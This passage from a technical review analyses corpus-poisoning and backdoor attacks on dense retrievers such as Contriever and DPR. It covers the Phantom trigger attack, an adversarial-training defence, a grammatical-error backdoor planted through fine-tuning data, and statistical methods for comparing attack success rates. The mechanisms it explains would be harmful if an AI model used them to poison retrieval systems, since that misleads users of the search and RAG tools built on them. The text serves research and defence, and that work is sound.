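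The evidence on vector length is indirect, because neither Zhong and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the lengths of poisoned vectors for Contriever-MS. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on that model did exploit length, and it lost most of its success when they filtered out long vectors. An attacker can therefore still gain from length after fine-tuning, though possibly less than before.

Wider angles would mean that each passage covers fewer queries. If a single passage reaches a share $p$ of the queries, and $n$ passages did so independently of each other, the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage would be

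$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the rerun with Contriever-MS, one passage reached the top results for 9.8% of MS MARCO queries. Ten independent passages would reach 64.3%, and the ten actual passages reached 60.9%. On NQ, one passage reached 48.4%, so ten independent passages would reach 99.9%, but the actual ten reached only 84.0%. The passages seem to reach mostly different queries on MS MARCO and to overlap heavily on NQ, which fits with fine-tuning having spread out the MS MARCO queries. This check is rough because the attack builds each passage for its own cluster of queries, so the passages aren't independent.

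The results on FiQA and SciFact show the same pattern. A passage built for general questions also ranked high for many finance questions with Contriever, but rarely did with Contriever-MS. However, spreading vectors out may not be enough to protect a retriever. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tested a training method that spreads vectors across more directions and found no consistent gain in robustness.

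The attacker's choice of queries could also make Contriever-MS appear more resistant to attack on MS MARCO, the corpus it was fine-tuned on, than on other corpora. To attack MS MARCO, Zhong and colleagues optimised their passages on its training queries, which Contriever-MS had also learned from. If the model gives those queries slightly different vectors from new ones, the passages would fit the training queries better than the test queries, and the attack would succeed less often on the test queries.

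### Training against poisoned passages

Fine-tuning on MS MARCO trains a retriever to recognize which passages answer a question, but not to reject poisoned text. Adversarial training adds poisoned passages to the training data as wrong answers, so the retriever learns to score them lower.

Li and Lupart fine-tuned SimLM, which had already been trained on MS MARCO, using 7,000 MS MARCO queries with a relevant passage each. They used their own attack to make one poisoned version of each passage and included these in the fine-tuning as wrong answers. The attack then succeeded less often on all six test sets, with an average relative reduction of 7.9%, so a success rate of 50% would fall to about 46%. Ordinary search accuracy didn't suffer, and average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002.

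The researchers call the experiment preliminary. It lacks a control in which SimLM gets the same extra fine-tuning without poisoned passages, so some of the small improvement could come from the extra training alone. They also tested only their own attack, which had produced the training examples. A retriever might learn to recognise the style of one attack and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

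*RAGuard* (2026) tests two retrievers on NFCorpus, a collection unlike their training data. One retriever was trained on ordinary NQ examples, and the other on a version of NQ in which 30% of the examples were poisoned, split evenly between three families of attack. With 30% of NFCorpus poisoned, the attack success rate was 0.8% for the ordinary retriever and 0.7% for the adversarially trained one. *RAGuard* concludes that adversarial training made no meaningful difference on this collection.

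This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the retrievers seldom returned poisoned passages even without it. Both retrievers were also very poor at ordinary search, with a recall of about 2% in the first five results. A useful test would need a retriever that works on the collection and an attack that often succeeds against that retriever.

### Retrievers with a backdoor

Fine-tuning can also make a retriever easier to attack, if poisoned examples enter the training data as correct answers. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used this in *Whispers in Grammars* to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the query contains a trigger. Their triggers are grammatical errors, which people can make without knowing that they activate the backdoor.

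The attacker put grammatical errors into both the question and its correct passage in 20% of the training pairs, leaving all the labels accurate. The errors came from a list of 1,037 substitutions based on 27 types of mistake in student essays. During training, the contrastive loss pulled each faulty question towards its faulty passage, so the retriever learned to match errors with errors. The attacker then added passages with errors to the collection. Creating these passages required no gradients, and they did not have to be about the subject of any query.

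In the main test, Long and colleagues fine-tuned DPR and inserted 10,000 such passages into the Wikipedia collection of 21 million. The backdoored DPR returned a poisoned passage in the top 5 for 0.53% of correctly written NQ questions, the same rate as a clean DPR, and for 18.9% of questions with errors. The backdoored DPR found a correct passage for 67.4% of correctly written questions, compared with 68.5% for the clean version. Ret-FR measured only on correctly written questions would be 99.5% for both models, so it would not reveal the backdoor.

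The main results don't include how often the clean DPR returned these passages for questions with errors, so some of the 18.9% could have happened without a backdoor. Long and colleagues made this comparison for Contriever, after fine-tuning it for only 1,000 steps. On questions with errors, the clean model returned an attacker's passage in the top 25 for 8.9% of queries, compared with 35.5% for the backdoored model.

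The choice of wrong passages in training had a large effect. As in the original DPR training, these passages came from the same batch or from BM25's top results (the hard negatives). The table gives the success rates of the backdoored DPR on WebQuestions queries that contain errors.

| Wrong passages per question | ASR@5 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 3.5% | 14.7% |
| 127 from the batch, 128 hard negatives | 12.5% | 35.3% |
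| 63 from the batch, 64 hard negatives | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| The same, leaving out tainted batch passages | 50.1% | 72.7% |
| 128 hard negatives | 59.9% | 82.7% |

Long and colleagues attribute this to the negatives used in training. A batch usually contains other tainted passages, so using them as negatives also trains the retriever not to match a faulty question with most faulty passages. Hard negatives are mostly clean and don't have this effect. When the team removed tainted passages from the batch negatives, success at k = 5 rose from 10.3% to 50.1%, which is good evidence for the explanation. Training with hard negatives alone might expose the attack, however, because the retriever then returned the attacker's passages for 14.5% of correctly written queries.

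These results apply to training data that the attacker has already tainted, so they don't mean that the hard negatives in Contriever-MS's fine-tuning made it easier to poison. Deleting the inserted passages leaves the backdoor in place, and the attacker can use it again by adding new passages with errors. Clipping long vectors is unlikely to help, because the passages with errors have vectors of ordinary length. In a smaller test, rewriting each query with ChatGPT before the search cut ASR@5 from 6.6% to 0.1%, though rewriting may change what the user meant.

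### The missing experiment

To separate the general effect of fine-tuning from an advantage at home, an experimenter would fine-tune one base model on NQ and, separately, on MS MARCO, then attack both versions and the base model on both collections. The rerun already supplies two of the three rows for a single passage, given here as Ret-FR at k = 20:

| Model | Attacked on NQ | Attacked on MS MARCO |
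|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 19.9% | 37.7% |
| Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| Contriever fine-tuned on NQ | not measured | not measured |

DPR-nq can't fill the last row, because it has a different architecture and pre-training. Let $F_{m,c}$ be the failure rate for a model fine-tuned on $m$ and attacked on $c$, with $m=0$ for the base model. The effect of fine-tuning away from home is

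$$G=\tfrac12\bigl[(F_{\mathrm{MS},\mathrm{NQ}}-F_{0,\mathrm{NQ}})+(F_{\mathrm{NQ},\mathrm{MS}}-F_{0,\mathrm{MS}})\bigr]$$

and the additional effect of being at home is

$$H=\tfrac12\bigl[(F_{\mathrm{MS},\mathrm{MS}}-F_{\mathrm{NQ},\mathrm{MS}})+(F_{\mathrm{NQ},\mathrm{NQ}}-F_{\mathrm{MS},\mathrm{NQ}})\bigr]$$

Each difference in $H$ compares two fine-tuned models on the same collection, so a collection that is harder to poison in general doesn't distort the result. The first half of $G$ is already known, since fine-tuning on MS MARCO raised the failure rate on NQ by 31.7 points. If a version fine-tuned on NQ also had a failure rate of about 90% on MS MARCO, Contriever-MS's high rate on MS MARCO would not be due to its having been fine-tuned on that corpus. If the NQ version's rate were nearer 70%, about 20 points of Contriever-MS's rate would be due to that fine-tuning.

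The two fine-tuned versions should have the same number of training pairs and steps, and the same method for choosing negative passages. MS MARCO has about four times as many training pairs as NQ, so the experimenter would have to use only a sample of them. The attacker's queries should come from a set used in neither the fine-tuning nor the final test, to avoid practising on queries the model has already learned. FiQA would be a useful third collection to attack, since neither version is fine-tuned on it.

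Equal budgets would mean 1, 10 and 50 passages of the same length, with enough steps for every attack to stop improving. The experimenter should also record benign thresholds, vector lengths and the angles between queries to show which of the possible mechanisms is at work. Results can vary between fine-tuning runs and between attacks, so each version needs several of both.

The attacks on NQ and MS MARCO would need 4,270 poisoned passages, given three fine-tuning runs per corpus, the base model and five attack seeds. Li and colleagues took 15 minutes per passage for 5,000 steps. At that rate, the attacks would take about 1,070 GPU hours, or just under six days on a server with eight GPUs like theirs. The original code, at four hours per passage, would take about three months on the same server.

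## Comparing retrievers under attack

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who wants to know which retriever is hardest to poison has to rely on published tables, whose rows often come from different attacks. Chaudhari and colleagues give one such table for their trigger attack, reporting Ret-FR for three triggers with passages built separately for DPR and Contriever-MS. The Contriever rates below come from their main experiments.

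| Retriever | Optimised tokens | "xbox" | "netflix" | "lebron james" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 256 | 36.7% | 29.3% | 62.0% | 42.7% |
| Contriever-MS | 128 | 48.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 31.6% |
| Contriever | not reported | 10.7% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

On average, the attack failed more often on DPR than on Contriever-MS, but only because of the trigger "lebron james". For both "xbox" and "netflix", it failed more often on Contriever-MS, with a mean failure rate of 44.0% across the two, compared with 33.0% for DPR. The median across all three triggers is also higher for Contriever-MS, at 40.0% compared with 36.7%. Contriever has the lowest failure rate for every trigger, though for "lebron james" it differs from Contriever-MS by only two failures (three compared with five).

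The passages used to attack DPR also had twice as many optimised tokens as those used against Contriever-MS. On Contriever, doubling the string from 128 to 256 tokens removed the last failures for "xbox", so a 128-token attack on DPR would probably have failed more often than the table shows. Chaudhari and colleagues don't explain the difference in length. They may have used a longer string for DPR because a shorter one did badly, which would itself be a sign of resistance.

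The collection may favour Contriever-MS, which was trained on MS MARCO, while DPR was not. If the budgets were equal and neither model had trained on the collection, DPR would probably look harder to attack relative to Contriever-MS than it does here. This is a guess, and the table doesn't have the data to estimate how large the change would be.

Chaudhari and colleagues also don't specify which version of DPR they used. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used released encoders for both DPR-nq and DPR-mul. The choice could make a large difference, because in the rerun by Li and colleagues, 50 universal passages reached 7.0% of NQ queries with DPR-nq and 24.4% with DPR-mul.

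### How precise a rate from 75 outcomes is

Each rate in the table is an estimate from a small sample of queries. On Contriever, the attack missed for "amazon" in 7 of 75 outcomes, or 9.3%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The simplest version is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from that rate. This version doesn't work when there are no misses, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

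The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate $F$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate $\hat F$:

$$|\hat F-F|\le z\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Solving for $F$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat F+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat F(1-\hat F)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 7 failures in 75 outcomes, the interval is 4.6% to 18.0%. For "spotify", where the attack on Contriever never failed, it is 0% to 4.9%. So even when the reported failure rate is 0.0%, the attack could fail on about one query in 20.

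Two of DPR's three failure rates, 36.7% for "xbox" and 62% for "lebron james", can't come from 75 outcomes. For "xbox", 27 failures would be 36.0% and 28 would be 37.3%. All three rates would fit 150 outcomes, with 55, 44 and 93 failures, and three runs of 50 queries would give that total. But the general set-up has 25 queries per run, and Chaudhari and colleagues mention no exception for DPR. The intervals below assume 150 outcomes for DPR and 75 for the others.

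| Retriever | "xbox" | "netflix" | "lebron james" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 29.4% to 44.6% | 22.6% to 37.1% | 54.0% to 69.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 37.1% to 59.1% | 29.7% to 51.3% | 2.9% to 14.7% |
| Contriever | 5.5% to 19.7% | 0.7% to 9.2% | 1.4% to 11.1% |

Two rates can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap slightly, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. For "xbox", DPR's rate is 11.3 points below Contriever-MS's, with a margin of error of about 14 points. For "netflix", the difference is 10.7 points and the margin about 13. Both differences could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that DPR is easier to attack with these two triggers. Only the 55-point difference for "lebron james" is clearly larger than its margin.

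### Queries that share a passage

These intervals are still too narrow because they treat all the outcomes as independent. The queries in one run share a single poisoned passage, so if the search ends with a poor passage, the attack will fail on many of them.

Suppose an experiment has $R$ runs with $m$ queries each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two queries in the same run. The number of independent outcomes that would give the same precision is

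$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Rm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2, the 75 outcomes from three runs of 25 queries carry about as much information as 13 independent outcomes (75 / 5.8). The confidence interval for a rate of 9.3% then widens to roughly 2% to 35%.

Chaudhari and colleagues don't report Ret-FR for each run, so the correlation in their experiments is unknown. However, Li and colleagues' results show that 0.2 is a realistic value. With their faster attack, the single-passage success rate on Contriever and NQ averaged 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points between seeds. With thousands of test queries, nearly all of that variation comes from the passages, so the correlation is approximately the variance between seeds divided by the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome:

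$$\rho\approx\frac{0.199^2}{0.731\times0.269}\approx0.20$$

It can also be close to zero. The same calculation gives less than 0.001 with one passage on Contriever-MS, where the rerun's standard deviation was 1.3 points.

The closest evidence from the Phantom experiments is how much end-to-end success varied between runs, which Chaudhari and colleagues report to the nearest query. For the hostile opinions, the variance averages almost three times what independent queries would produce, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between queries. For refusals, the variance is no larger than it would be if queries were independent. These figures depend on the reader model as well as the retriever, and each comes from only three runs, so they are a rough guide at best.

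The test with more queries per run, mentioned earlier, gave these rates for Contriever:

| Trigger | 25 queries per run | 50 queries per run | 75 queries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iphone" | 9.3% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| "netflix" | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| "xbox" | 10.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The order of the triggers stays the same, and each change is well within the sampling error of the first column. The 5.6% rate is puzzling, because three runs of 75 queries make 225 outcomes, and no whole number of failures out of 225 rounds to 5.6%. Twelve failures would be 5.3% and 13 would be 5.8%.

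As Chaudhari and colleagues say, this test is evidence that the attack remains effective on more queries. But it does much less to improve the precision of the estimates, because it still involves only three runs. The next table shows how precise the estimates from different designs would be if the correlation were 0.2.

| Runs | Queries per run | Outcomes | Equivalent independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
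| 3 | 25 | 75 | 13 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 14 |
| 3 | 75 | 225 | 14 |
| 9 | 25 | 225 | 39 |

With three runs, even an unlimited number of queries would provide only as much information as 15 independent outcomes. Building six more passages would improve the estimate far more than testing the same three on more queries.

The triggers are also a sample. The difference between DPR and Contriever-MS was −11.3 points for "xbox", −10.7 for "netflix" and +55.3 for "lebron james", with a mean of 11.1 and a standard deviation of 38. If these were three random triggers from a large population, a 95% interval for the average difference (using the t-distribution) would run from −84 to +106 points. That covers nearly the whole possible range of −100 to +100, so the three triggers provide almost no evidence about which retriever is harder to attack in general.

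### How many MS MARCO queries?

Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries for MS MARCO. With that many, the choice of queries would cause negligible sampling error, about half a percentage point for a success rate of 95%. But as noted earlier, the rerun's single-run success rates with 50 passages are all multiples of 1/43.

| Retriever | ASR@20 | Successes, if out of 43 | 95% interval, if out of 43 |
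|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 97.7% | 42 | 87.9% to 99.6% |
| Contriever-MS | 95.3% | 41 | 84.5% to 98.7% |
| DPR-mul | 25.6% | 11 | 14.9% to 40.2% |
| ANCE | 11.6% | 5 | 5.1% to 24.5% |
| DPR-nq | 4.7% | 2 | 1.3% to 15.5% |

Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Rates reported to one decimal place can take 1,001 values from 0.0% to 100.0%, and 43 queries can produce only 44 of them. If each of the five rates were equally likely to be any of the 1,001, all five would match about once in six million cases. Rates aren't spread that evenly, and a match with another small denominator would have looked just as striking, but neither point makes coincidence likely. The 4.7% rate also requires at least 43 queries.

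The rerun's averages for one and ten passages fit the same explanation. Five seeds with 43 queries each give 215 outcomes, and all ten averages match a whole number of successes out of 215. This is weaker evidence, since about a fifth of all one-decimal rates would match and three of the ten averages are zero. One average from the faster version, 63.2% for Contriever-MS with ten passages, does not quite match, since the closest possible rate is 63.3% (136 out of 215). Rounding each run's rate before averaging could explain the difference.

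The number 43 plausibly comes from the "test" part of BEIR's MS MARCO. *Dataset Card for beir/msmarco/test*, from the ir-datasets software package for distributing search collections, lists 43 queries for that part. ir-datasets' *Dataset Card for beir/msmarco/dev* lists 6,980 for the "dev" part. BEIR's dataset table also gives 6,980 queries for MS MARCO, but beside a list of parts that includes "test", so a researcher could easily copy 6,980 from the table and then load the 43 queries.

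Arithmetic and file names suggest that Li and colleagues did so. The evaluation code or a list of results for each query would show whether they did. If they did, each query accounts for 2.3 percentage points, and the ranking of the three weakest results in the table is uncertain.

Zhong and colleagues also list 6,980 test queries, but their MS MARCO results appear to mix the two sets. The nonzero rates for ANCE (2.3% and 11.6%) and DPR-mul (4.7% and 16.3%) are all multiples of 1/43. None of Contriever's rates is, and DPR-nq's 0.1% would be impossible with 43 queries, because a single success would give 2.3%. For Contriever-MS, the rates with 10 and 50 passages are also multiples of 1/43, but the 2.4% with one passage is not.

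If so, the original comparison on MS MARCO used different queries for different retrievers. With 50 passages, DPR-mul's 16.3% would be 7 successes out of 43, with an interval of 8.1% to 30.0%. DPR-nq's 13.9% is well within that range, so the gap between the two versions of DPR could easily be due to chance.

A small test set can't explain why the two papers disagree so much about Contriever-MS, though. The model's original rate of 34.9% would be 15 of the 43 queries, compared with 41 in the rerun, so at least 26 of the same 43 queries would have had to change from failure to success. The two papers also disagree about Contriever-MS on NQ, which has 3,452 test queries.

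### Variation between seeds

Even a test with thousands of queries can mislead if it uses only one set of poisoned passages, because their quality depends on the random seed. The standard deviation of 19.9 points for a single passage on Contriever and NQ is an extreme case, and it fell to 0.2 points with 50 passages.

The 73.1% average for a single passage is therefore imprecise. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 19.9 points, the standard error is 8.9 points and the 95% interval is roughly 48% to 98%. The rerun of the original code averaged 80.1% on the same test, and Zhong and colleagues reported 84.2%. All three results could come from equally good attacks. Li and colleagues' faster version did better than the original code on DPR and ANCE but not on Contriever. Readers need the spread between seeds to judge whether such differences come from the code or from chance.

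The results vary less with 50 passages partly because the attack succeeds on 99.4% of queries, which leaves little room for variation. Also, a query counts as a success if any of the 50 passages reaches the top 20, so one poor passage has little effect on the result. Only the second reason would apply to a retriever with a moderate success rate. Even if a single run is enough for 50 passages on Contriever, it may not be enough on DPR-mul.

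Running more seeds would take little compute for single-passage attacks. With a standard deviation of 19.9 points, an experimenter would need 16 seeds to bring the standard error down to 5 points, which would take four GPU hours at the faster version's 15 minutes per passage.

### A protocol for fair comparisons

A comparison should test every retriever on the same queries and collection, with the same k. The experimenters should name the exact version of each model and publish the query identifiers, which would have prevented the uncertainty over the 43 queries. They should include at least one collection that none of the retrievers was trained on. If they also test on a collection that one of the retrievers was trained on, they should report that result separately.

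The retrievers should also use the same similarity function, but this can conflict with testing each one as people use it. Contriever's ordinary accuracy fell by 6.9 points when Zhong and colleagues ranked its passages by cosine similarity. If two retrievers normally use different functions, experimenters can test each with its usual function, then test both with the same one. The first test is more useful for choosing a retriever, and the second for finding out why the failure rates differ. In both tests, experimenters should optimise the poisoned passages for the function being tested.

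An equal budget means the same limits on the number of passages, their length in tokens and computing time. Within those limits, the attacker should be free to choose the best settings for each retriever, because identical settings can suit one retriever better than another, as the tests of AGGD showed. The experimenters should choose the settings, and the best seed if they select one from several, using development queries kept separate from the test queries.

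A poorly tuned attack could distort a comparison of retrievers, as a weak baseline did in research on ordinary search. Ma and colleagues reran DPR and the word-matching method BM25 with their own software. Their DPR results were almost identical to the original ones, but their BM25 results were better on all five question collections, by nearly seven points on average in the first 20 results. The original DPR paper had found little benefit in combining the two methods, but with the stronger BM25, Ma and colleagues found a significant improvement on most of the collections.

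If the queries are the same, the experimenters can compare the retrievers query by query. The conclusion can then depend on which queries the passages reached, even when the overall rates stay the same. Suppose that the rerun's 50 passages reached 11 of 43 queries with DPR-mul and 5 with ANCE. If the 5 are all among the 11, the retrievers differ on six queries, all reached only with DPR-mul. A split at least this uneven would happen 3% of the time if the retrievers were equally vulnerable. If the 5 and the 11 have no queries in common, the retrievers differ on 16 queries, which split 11 to 5. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would happen 21% of the time. The published rates don't show which case is closer to the truth.

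Ma and colleagues used a paired test for their accuracy figures and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five retrievers make ten pairs, so a 5% threshold would become 0.5% for each pair. Neither of the two cases above would be significant at that threshold.

A paired test on one set of passages allows for the choice of queries but not for the choice of passages or triggers. To include those, the experimenters can resample the results:

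1. Draw triggers at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the experiment. Use the same draw for both retrievers.
2. For each trigger, draw from the passages built for it. Do this separately for each retriever, since each has its own passages.
3. Draw from the test queries for that trigger, again using the same draw for both retrievers.
4. Calculate the two failure rates and their difference.

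After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. For a universal attack, the first step is omitted, and the second draws whole sets of passages, because the attacker builds each set so that its passages cover different groups of queries.

Chaudhari and colleagues' table allows only the first step, in which drawing three triggers with replacement gives 27 equally likely draws. DPR has the higher failure rate in the 19 draws that include "lebron james", and Contriever-MS has the higher rate in the other eight, so the ranking reverses in 30% of the draws. Resampling from only three triggers also tends to understate the uncertainty. If the standard deviation of 38 points is typical, a margin of error of 10 points would take between 50 and 60 triggers. That is feasible, since Chaudhari and colleagues attacked the retriever with 198 different words when studying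 which triggers work.

The experimenters should also report each retriever's ordinary search accuracy on the same collection. On MS MARCO, Contriever-MS is better than Contriever at ordinary search, and the trigger attack also failed more often against it. DPR has lower recall on MS MARCO than either of them, so the attack's high failure rates against DPR would be a poor reason to choose it for this collection.

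Ordinary accuracy also helps check that the experimenters loaded the right model and built the index correctly. On NQ, Ma and colleagues found a correct answer in DPR's first 20 results for 79.5% of questions, compared with 79.4% in the original paper. Zhong and colleagues report ordinary accuracy only for Contriever, in their test of clipping. Their attack results for Contriever-MS differ widely from those of Li and colleagues, and ordinary accuracy figures from both teams would help show whether they tested the same model.
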